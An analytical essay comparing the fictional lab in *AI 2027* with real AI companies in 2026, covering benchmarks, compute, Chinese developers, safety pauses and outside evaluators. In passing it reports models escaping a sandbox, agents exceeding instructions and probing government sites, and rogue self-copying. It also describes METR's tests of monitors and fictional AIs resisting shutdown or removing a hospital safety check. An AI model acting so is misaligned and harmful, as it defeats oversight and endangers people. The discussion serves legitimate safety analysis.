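| Remote Labor Index | November | About 21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |
| GDPx | November | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 16.4% (Fable 5.2) |

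Google is further back on GDPx. Its best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9 percent, and Gemini 4 Neon, which some users call the best model in the world, came sixth with 10.1 percent. Kan and colleagues consider Google decisively behind in almost every field they test. But SemiAnalysis, which predicted the demise of Gemini earlier in the year, now says it was clearly wrong.

Which model leads also depends on the area. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Kan and colleagues likewise rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but consider it bad at software engineering. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead grows through coding and AI research, so the company that leads overall may not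 be the one best placed to increase its lead.

### How a lead can be an illusion

Outsiders mostly compare released models, and release dates alone can create an apparent lead. Suppose two companies are exactly level and each releases its best model every 2.4 months, about the time between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If their releases alternate evenly, whichever company released last will seem to be 1.2 months ahead until the other releases its next model.

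Uneven release timing can create a larger false impression of a lead. Suppose each company releases a model every T months, and Company B always releases d months after Company A. A seems T − d months ahead until B's release, and B then seems d months ahead until A's next one. If T is 2.4 and d is 0.5, A seems 1.9 months ahead for about two weeks. Timing could therefore produce almost the whole two-month range in the AI Futures Project's estimate.

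Google's autumn releases show how quickly these comparisons can change. In early September, its new Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 on Epoch AI's index. On 30 September, Google gave some partners Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, and on 13 October it released the model to everyone. A comparison of public models in mid-September would have made Google look much further behind than it was, since Argon must have been nearly ready. Google's lag also changes by almost two weeks depending on which of Argon's two release dates is used.

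Ranking companies by their public models can also put the wrong one first, because companies have models they haven't released. In February 2026 the reader who objected to naming a leader also guessed that the public was getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies had them, and a member of the AI Futures Project agreed. The gap was soon longer for at least one important model. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June. The Information reported that OpenAI accidentally made several unreleased models available in its Codex app in April.

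Safety filters sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues publish a second GDPx ranking that leaves out those fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They find both rankings defensible, because a blocked model is less useful but a refusal doesn't show a lack of ability. OpenAI comes first in both. The second ranking is probably the better guide to what a company can do in its own research, where it can switch the filters off.

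A lead may also show only on hard problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks. A test of ordinary requests would miss most of the difference between the two models.

Finally, scores from different dates may not be comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in Lee's analysis and 169 in late October, under the same name. That three-point rise equals the gap between Google and first place. Fable 5.1 also rose by two points, so the ranking did not change, but someone who mixed the two sets of scores could easily report a lead that doesn't exist.

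### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google owns about a quarter of the AI computing power that chip makers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. By Epoch AI's count, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

But the companies that own the chips aren't always the ones developing AI with them. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the rented chips as the cloud companies' property. Google DeepMind can use only some of Google's chips, because about half of them serve Google's cloud business and others run products such as search and advertising.

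Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the relevant figures for developers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought.

| Developer | Estimated computing power in use, December 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Approximate share of the world's working total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
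| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

The last column divides each central estimate by a world total of 16 million and by one of 12 million. Those totals come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and allow one or two quarters for new chips to come into use. The same article puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent and the five developers' combined share at probably less than half. The five developers would add only about 330 to 580 points to the concentration index, which is about 1,000 before the merger on the scenario's figures.

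OpenBrain's 20 percent share is for August 2027, so OpenAI's smaller share in December 2025 doesn't contradict it. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both rates lasted until August 2027, OpenAI's share would be about 18 to 23 percent. This crude extrapolation makes 20 percent look reasonable for one developer.

OpenAI wouldn't necessarily be far ahead with that share. Google DeepMind may already have had more computing power in 2025, because the two companies' ranges overlap so much. Anthropic had less but is catching up. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

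OpenAI also used only about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, and the rest to serve its users. That leaves about 5 to 7 percent of the world's total for research. Dean had expected the leading company to use a shrinking share of its computing power for customers, not a growing one. The 20 percent could therefore prove right while the computing power available for research falls well short of OpenBrain's.

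Computing power can also change hands quickly without new construction. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about half as much computing power as SpaceXAI was using in total at the end of 2025. In *AI 2027* the President has to intervene to move a rival's data centres to OpenBrain, whereas SpaceX agreed to rent its data centres to a rival. A government that wanted to repeat the scenario's merger would also have to deal with the cloud companies, which own most of the machines.

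Revenue is distributed differently from computing power and model capability. At the end of 2025 Anthropic used about a third less computing power than OpenAI, but its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This gap is much wider than the one between Chinese and American models, so a company's sales are a poor measure of how capable its AI is. Sales matter more for future development, because companies use the money to buy chips.

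### China's separate companies

*AI 2027* correctly predicted a Chinese shortage of computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world, according to an entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It is less clear how Chinese developers divide the country's chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far. *AI 2027* gives DeepCent almost half of China's computing power by mid-2026, but there is no real figure to compare with that share.

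China actually had at least ten serious AI developers at about the time when the scenario has the country's AI companies gathering around DeepCent. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese company filings from August, describes five independent developers that have pulled ahead of other start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai). Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance also have frontier models.

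It isn't obvious which of them DeepCent would be. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among models whose weights anyone can download. In October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best of these models at cybersecurity.

The companies do share investors. Tencent has invested in all five of the independent developers and Alibaba in three, though both also compete with them. In April 2026 The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest in DeepSeek. Tencent has since invested, which financially links the two companies that gave DeepCent its name. WireScreen lists Tencent among the reported investors in DeepSeek's June round, along with the battery maker CATL and the online retailer JD, but doesn't list Alibaba.

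Tencent's investment in DeepSeek gives it very little control. The commercial investors reportedly accepted non-voting units and agreed to keep them for five years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has an 81.6 percent interest in its Chinese company and kept the votes. The only outside investor with a vote is a national AI fund that owns 0.28 percent.

Buying shares in a company doesn't combine its staff, computing power or research with the buyer's. A shareholder has a claim on profits and sometimes a vote, but no automatic right to see model weights or move researchers from one company to another. Companies can also depend on one another without merging. SpaceX rents its chips to Anthropic while developing competing models. The Information reported that Tencent's engineers used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate and tune their own Hy3 model.

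The founders seem to expect their companies to stay separate. MiniMax and Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and the other three were reportedly preparing or considering listings in August. The government could still intervene, and it already has some ownership it could use. WireScreen traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Chinese company to 18 government bodies, all of which invest through funds and partnerships. But these bodies range from the national pension fund to a district asset office, and making them act together would take a political decision. Shared investors might make a merger easier after such a decision, but they are not evidence that Beijing has made one.

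In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain. The closest real measurements of this gap compare the best closed models with open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Epoch AI's comparison of overall capability since January | About 4 months |
| 16 October | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
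| 3 December | Raschka's calculation for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Artificial Analysis scores | About 3 months |

The first of these comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which also reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. To get the October figure, Epoch AI looked at when closed models had reached the same level. GLM-5.3 scored 160 in cybersecurity, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April).

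The table doesn't show a trend, because the measures differ. It also leaves out unreleased models. If the best American companies were using models two months ahead of their public ones, while Moonshot released everything immediately, Raschka's three-month gap would be five months. Benchmark scores may also overstate the open models' abilities. In Epoch AI's October test of models on its own work, open models struggled even on the well-defined tasks that suited the closed models best.

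On these figures, the scenario's six-month lag was a reasonable guess for China as a whole. China has stayed that close without merging its AI companies and, as far as anyone knows, without stealing a real equivalent of OpenBrain's Agent-2.

### A growing lead or a changing leader

A company that is ahead this month may be pulling away, or it may just have released a model more recently. Recording when each company first reaches several fixed scores on the same test can show which is happening. The lead is growing if the second company reaches the first score one month late, the next two months late and the one after that four months late. If the companies take turns reaching scores first, only the order is changing. A steady delay would match what *AI 2027* shows for OpenBrain's American rivals.

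The best time to check whether a company is as far behind as OpenBrain's rivals is when it releases a new flagship model. At that distance, the new model couldn't beat one that a competitor had been selling for months. Google came a little closer to this in October, when it released Gemini 4 Argon three points behind models that were already available. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept matching or overtaking each other on at least some tests.

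A company that was pulling ahead of the others should also begin to win in fields where it used to be weak. For example, OpenAI would catch up in software engineering, or Anthropic would take the lead in mathematics. If each keeps its own strengths for another year, it will be more accurate to say that they specialise, and that one leads the other only in a particular kind of work.

The companies' private models are the hardest part to check. Outside evaluators with access to test them could compare the models each company uses in its own research. Without that access, a long delay before a model's release, like OpenBrain's with Agent-3, would be a warning sign.

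A developer whose research computing power grew faster than everyone else's for a year or two could turn a short lead into a long one. The evidence so far suggests this is not happening, because Anthropic's total spending on computing is growing faster than OpenAI's, from a smaller base.

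## Whether it matters which company leads

OpenAI and Anthropic keep overtaking each other and Google DeepMind is close behind, so a scenario written now could reasonably put any of the three in the lead. Harms thinks the companies differ notably, and SE Gyges thinks a story about Google would differ in places from one about OpenAI. If the differences are large, a forecast about OpenBrain combines several stories that might end differently, but an invented company loses very little detail that matters if the real ones would all act much the same under pressure.

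A company's actions when its published policy was expensive to follow are better evidence than the policy itself, which only describes what the company intends to do. There were several such cases in 2026.

### Holding back a dangerous model

Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software, and waited about two months before releasing a model of that class generally.

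OpenAI's closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it delayed on 28 September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic worried about what people would do with its model, and OpenAI worried about what its model would do by itself. Both gave up some sales. But a company can hold back a release and still use the model for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

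Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to some partners two weeks before everyone else. This is ordinary commercial practice and doesn't show that Google thought the model was dangerous, although it looks a little like what Anthropic did with Mythos.

Decisions about release may also come too late. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, points out that some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using a model internally. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught that year's incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

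### Pausing

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. The first pause, in August, came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company also shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, came after OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts it as the second in three months.

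OpenAI has since described some changes it has already made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, is closer to an aspiration. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star".

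In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its written policy. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down.

Someone going by reputation would probably have expected Anthropic to pause and OpenAI to drop its promises. But OpenAI paused because its own systems had misbehaved, and we don't know what Anthropic would do after similar incidents. The September pause also lasted only about eleven days and may have been less of a sacrifice than it seems. OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Chips that weren't training models could perhaps have served customers.

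A company also has to recognise when it has reached the point where it planned to be more careful. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's account of the risks from automating its own research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

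Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

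These statements don't show that AI helps Anthropic more than it helps Google. A comparison with last year includes the effect of more chips and staff, which the research multiplier in *AI 2027* leaves out, so Anthropic could be moving twice as fast as a year ago with a multiplier well below 2.

### Letting outsiders in

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and specifies that an evaluator shouldn't own equity in the company it evaluates.

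OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

On paper, then, Anthropic offers METR more than OpenAI offers its four assessors. METR's first big report on Anthropic after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less encouraging. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, this information "could accelerate other AI developers". The report still gives METR's main conclusions about risk and describes the kinds of evidence that are missing, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

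SE Gyges had predicted in September that the arrangement wouldn't work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR had disclosed connections to AI companies that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies, and it works from a research centre where some of those employees also work.

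The point about revocable authority applies equally to OpenAI, or to any company that invites evaluators in voluntarily. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

Another rough measure of a company's openness is how often outsiders publish about it. METR's updates page lists six reviews or tests of Anthropic in 2026, two of OpenAI and none that covers only Google. Google may be less open, or it may just work with other evaluators.

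METR has run the same kind of test on Anthropic and OpenAI, with fairly similar results. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October METR published a similar three-week test of OpenAI, which it ran with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both tests found several new weaknesses. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began, though it now monitors those of its most capable models.

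### An assessment without a ranking

In early 2026 METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI using the same process. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR then considered whether the companies' own AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

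METR made an effort not to invite comparisons between the companies, although this would be a good basis for comparative safety ratings because the method and dates were the same for everyone. Each company could leave at any point unannounced, and could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions and is unusually frank about these limits, including its need for good relations with the companies.

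A score based on this material would partly measure how much each company was willing to disclose. A company that disclosed its weak safeguards could easily score worse than one that kept quiet.

### Who can overrule the managers

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose other businesses can pay for DeepMind's research. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and rent most of their computing power. This gives them more reason to sell a strong model quickly, although Google also has a search business to defend.

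OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that is supposed to be able to put the company's mission ahead of profit. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, and a trust whose members own no shares can elect most of Anthropic's board.

Formal control can be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI has changed its structure since then, but the episode showed that employees and a large partner could make the board's legal authority impossible to use.

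In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team asks for Agent-4 to be shelved. Whether the company agrees might depend on how many researchers would resign if it shelved the model and how many would resign if it didn't. We couldn't learn this from a chart of who appoints whom.

### Pressures the companies share

The companies' actions after September are the strongest evidence that they are alike. Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis both backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models in November.

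Someone can sincerely want every company to slow down and still think it pointless to slow down alone, so this position isn't necessarily hypocritical. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, and Siddiqui notes that agreement could be hard to reach. Anthropic's decision in February is consistent with the same view, since a company that has dropped its unilateral commitments can still join a collective pause.

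If they all reason that way, replacing one leader with another changes little as long as the competition stays the same. The number of close rivals and how much each trusts the others would matter more than which company leads. Cotra applies this idea to Magma, whose behaviour comes mainly from its situation.

Still, OpenAI paused on its own twice, and Anthropic let METR's staff in before OpenAI announced its own agreements. Competition limits how much a company can give up for safety, but the companies seem to have some choice within that limit.

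### Agent-2 at three real companies

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is training Agent-2 in January 2027, and the model triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if the model escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into servers and copy itself. OpenBrain gives this danger as its official reason for not releasing the model, but *AI 2027* makes clear that the company really wants to concentrate on its own research.

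The table compares OpenBrain with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It assumes that each company had Agent-2 in OpenBrain's place, with the same rivals and the same government, and behaved as it actually did in 2026.

| What happens in *AI 2027* | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public doesn't get Agent-2 | Same at first, but selected organisations probably get it | Probably the same | Cannot be judged |
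| The company uses Agent-2 for research | Same | Same | Same |
| Few people outside the company and government know what it can do | Changes | Probably changes, perhaps after a delay | Cannot be judged |
| The company shows it to the government | Same | Same | Same |
| Training continues despite warning signs | Cannot be judged | Changes if Agent-2 misbehaves | Cannot be judged |
| China steals the weights | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
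| The next model reasons in a form people can't read | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best precedent for the first row. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies, so Anthropic would have the same reason to let defenders use it early. The Department of Defense would then have a smaller advantage in cyberwarfare than it gets in the story. If Anthropic again waited about two months before a general release, the public would have a model of this class around March, when OpenBrain is already working with Agent-3.

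One reason to doubt this is that a model that triples the speed of AI research is worth far more to a competitor than one that finds software flaws. Anthropic has already redacted parts of METR's report to avoid helping other developers. It might offer Agent-2 only for security work, or wait much longer to release it.

If OpenAI were the leading company, the main difference would be that it might pause training. Agent-2 is trained continuously and gets new weights every day, so a pause would leave it at that day's version. But OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed things its models had done, while the finding about Agent-2 is only that it could survive outside the company, so OpenAI might well continue training.

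A pause also loses more research as research speeds up. If eleven days without training stopped all algorithmic progress, OpenAI would lose about 33 days of ordinary research with a multiplier of 3, while OpenBrain would lose 275 days, or about nine months, with its August multiplier of 25. In both cases the delay is eleven calendar days, less than a fifth of the two months by which DeepCent trails in September 2027. OpenBrain could therefore pause that long and stay ahead, but it probably couldn't fix Agent-4 in that time.

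In the story, only the immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials and many Chinese spies know Agent-2's full capabilities. If the company were Anthropic or OpenAI, and it kept its current arrangements with outside evaluators, the evaluators working inside it would probably know too. They might have to leave the details out of anything they published, but they could warn that something important was missing, as METR did in November.

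It is hard to say how Google DeepMind would act. SE Gyges's guess that Google would keep such a model to itself is reasonable, but there is no Google case like Mythos or OpenAI's pauses to test it against.

Whichever company had Agent-2 would use it for research, as all three already do with their current models. Like OpenBrain, the company would also brief the government, because the executive branch is about the only thing that could stop the company.

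The theft in February matters more to the plot than anything else in the table. In *AI 2027* the attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers running Agent-2. Each server leaks about 4 percent of the model, and the whole theft takes less than two hours. Preventing such a theft depends on staff screening and server security, and the companies' release policies and pauses show very little about either. OpenAI's rule against live internet access applies to training, so it wouldn't cover these servers, which are running copies of the model. Turning off a model's output wouldn't stop someone from copying its weights.

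The next turning point comes in March, when OpenBrain lets Agent-3 think in "neuralese", strings of numbers that carry far more information than words but that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the AIs that automate research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". A company that gave up some efficiency to keep its models' reasoning readable could therefore change the outcome more than one that delayed a release. To predict which company would do this, we would need to know how much efficiency it would give up and how close its rivals were.

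### Veld's three companies

Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), written with help from the AI Futures Project, has companies make different choices about whether to keep their models' reasoning readable. It gives OpenBrain two invented American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each about a month behind. NeuroMorph copies OpenBrain's use of unreadable reasoning. Elaris finds that such reasoning makes bad behaviour harder to catch, and keeps its own model's reasoning in text to protect its reputation for reliability.

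Elaris falls behind as a result, even though it has more computing power than OpenBrain. It adopts neuralese only after NeuroMorph's research on reading models' internal activity gives it a safer way to do so. By then Elaris spends 7 percent of its computing power on safety, while OpenBrain spends 3 percent. NeuroMorph has raised its share from 4 to 9 percent because one of its models removed a safety check from hospital software and four patients died.

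The deaths happen because competition pushes the companies to sell their models early. The deaths also alarm the public, so Congress and the White House are more ready to act when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. Veld argues that a close race gives companies less time for safety but also lets society see powerful AI sooner.

The merger also favors a different company in each story. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government gives the trailing companies' computing power to OpenBrain because OpenBrain leads. In Veld's story, Elaris first absorbs NeuroMorph, and then the President makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. The government has a choice there because the second company is nearly as capable as the first.

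Veld's third point is that more companies means more variety among the AIs, which raises both the chance that at least one company builds an aligned AI and the chance that at least one builds a misaligned one.

| | At least one aligned AI | At least one misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 30% | 70% |
| Three companies that succeed or fail independently | 66% | 97% |
| Three companies that always succeed or fail together | 30% | 70% |

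If three independent companies each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If they all use the same methods under the same pressure, three companies are no better than one, so the benefit Veld hopes for depends on the companies being different. It also depends on which AI would win, and Veld sees arguments on both sides. An honest AI can prove its case more easily, but a misaligned one is free to break laws and hurt people.

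In the ending, Agent-4 escapes and spreads to other countries. It and China's AI then bargain with Elaris's AI, and the three agree to build a new AI that will enforce a treaty and divide up space. Veld was surprised by how much this resembled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Alternative endings had run into problems, and Veld couldn't tell whether this was a lack of imagination or something real.

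The story doesn't show the effect of the extra companies alone, because Veld also changed Agent-4, which resists being shut down, and made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Elaris succeeds partly because Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. A better test would add the two rivals to *AI 2027* and change nothing else.

NeuroMorph and Elaris are also invented, so they show that differences between companies can matter, but not that the real companies differ in these ways. A reader who commented on the story asked for a separate version for each of the five American companies that might lead, and added that the details could depend on who came second, third and fourth. Five companies can finish in 120 different orders, which is too many to write a version for each.

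Another approach is to vary the number of leading developers without naming them. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* does this with five core scenarios, which differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings, for a manageable total of ten, but a reader can't use them to work out whether Google would behave differently from Anthropic.

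### Wargames with separate companies

Several companies are easier to represent in a wargame than in a story, because a different person can make each company's decisions. The *AI 2027* team keeps the American companies separate in its wargames.

Veld's scenario has months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty, which felt a bit too fast and too optimistic to Kokotajlo. But he takes the idea seriously because similar things happen quite often in his team's exercises.

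The games are good evidence that such a sequence is possible, because people playing these roles can get there without a writer forcing them to. They don't measure how likely it is. If ten games out of 25 ended in a treaty, that wouldn't mean the real chance of a treaty was 40 percent, because the result would also depend on who was playing, what the rules allowed and how far ahead each company started. Players who have only an afternoon may be more willing to settle than real governments, and they can make bold moves without risking a real company or a real war.

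Wargame organisers could study whether the leader's identity matters by keeping the starting position fixed and changing only which company is ahead. They would need many games. Splitting 25 games equally among three companies gives about eight each. If the real rates of agreement were 50 percent under one leader and 25 percent under another, the expected result would be four agreements against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The players would also be acting out their own ideas of OpenAI or Google, so even a large difference might only reflect the companies' reputations.

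## How readers and graders match an invented company to a real one

OpenBrain is an invented company, so anyone who wants to check what *AI 2027* predicts about its revenue first has to choose a real company to compare it with. Whether the forecast counts as right can depend on that choice.

When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026, it matched the scenario's leading company to OpenAI. The scenario had predicted that this company's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its recent pace) would be $18 billion. OpenAI had reached about $20 billion, so the prediction was slightly low. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a similar figure and put the previous year's at roughly $6 billion (Fortune, 2026).

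The scenario predicted faster growth in valuations than occurred. It had leading companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion in October. Lifland later explained in comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the team had scored valuation at 44 percent of the predicted speed, and that the valuation and revenue scores averaged 80 percent. The revenue score must therefore have been about 116 percent.

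If the team had chosen Anthropic, the revenue prediction would have been a clear miss, because Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, half the scenario's figure.

OpenAI was a reasonable choice. It sold more than Anthropic, and Dean had based the revenue forecast on OpenAI's sales of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. But Dean didn't tie the forecast to OpenAI. If Google or Meta took the lead, the forecast would cover only its AI business, as if that were a separate start-up. Without this condition, Google could pass the revenue target on advertising alone. In a separate note on data centre ownership, Dean suggests reading the leading company's figures as describing "the top 1-3 AI companies", which could give a grader three companies to choose from.

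The AI Futures Project used evidence from several companies to grade predictions without numbers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which booked a trip in its launch animation, matched the prediction about personal assistants. Anthropic's Claude Code, which had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September 2025, matched the one about coding agents. Both predictions are about the whole industry, so it is fair to use evidence from any company. It is less clear that a grader should do this for a prediction about OpenBrain, as Alexander did when he credited the scenario with foreseeing the fight over Fable.

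The more companies a grader can choose from, the easier it is to find a match. Suppose an incident has a 20 percent chance of happening at each of five companies, independently of the others. A prediction that it will happen at the leading company has a 20 percent chance of coming true, but a prediction that it will happen at one or more of the five has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

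### A prediction market's definition of OpenBrain

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. Its market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* defines OpenBrain as whichever AI company leads in the United States at the time. OpenBrain could therefore be OpenAI in March and Anthropic in December.

The creator doesn't define what makes a company the leader. When a trader asked what would happen if the leader were a division of a larger company, the creator proposed using revenue from its AI services, such as Gemini subscriptions, based on internal revenue reports that outsiders may never see.

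An AI-generated summary of that answer goes further than the creator did, and uses the revenue reports to decide which company is the leader. This would be nearly circular for a question about revenue, because the creator would treat the company with the most AI revenue as OpenBrain and then check whether OpenBrain had enough revenue.

The creator also left out questions that nobody could settle, such as whether OpenAI has a secret Agent-1 helping with its research. Agent-1 belongs to OpenBrain, so the creator was thinking of OpenAI even after just defining OpenBrain as whichever company currently leads.

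### Three ways to score the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project says the scenario's leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. The year isn't over, but autumn's figures are close enough to test different ways of choosing the real company to compare with it.

Two reports of OpenAI's revenue in September were quite different. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, the Financial Times put its run rate at nearly $50 billion, and a day later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year. But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had already reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion.

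The lower figure fits OpenAI's actual sales better. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, OpenAI's run rate grew by roughly 70 percent in the third quarter, and revenue for the quarter was about $10 billion. A run rate that rose from $29 billion to $50 billion would average about $40 billion a year, or $10 billion for the quarter. The higher figure may measure something else, such as everything customers pay for OpenAI's models through its partners.

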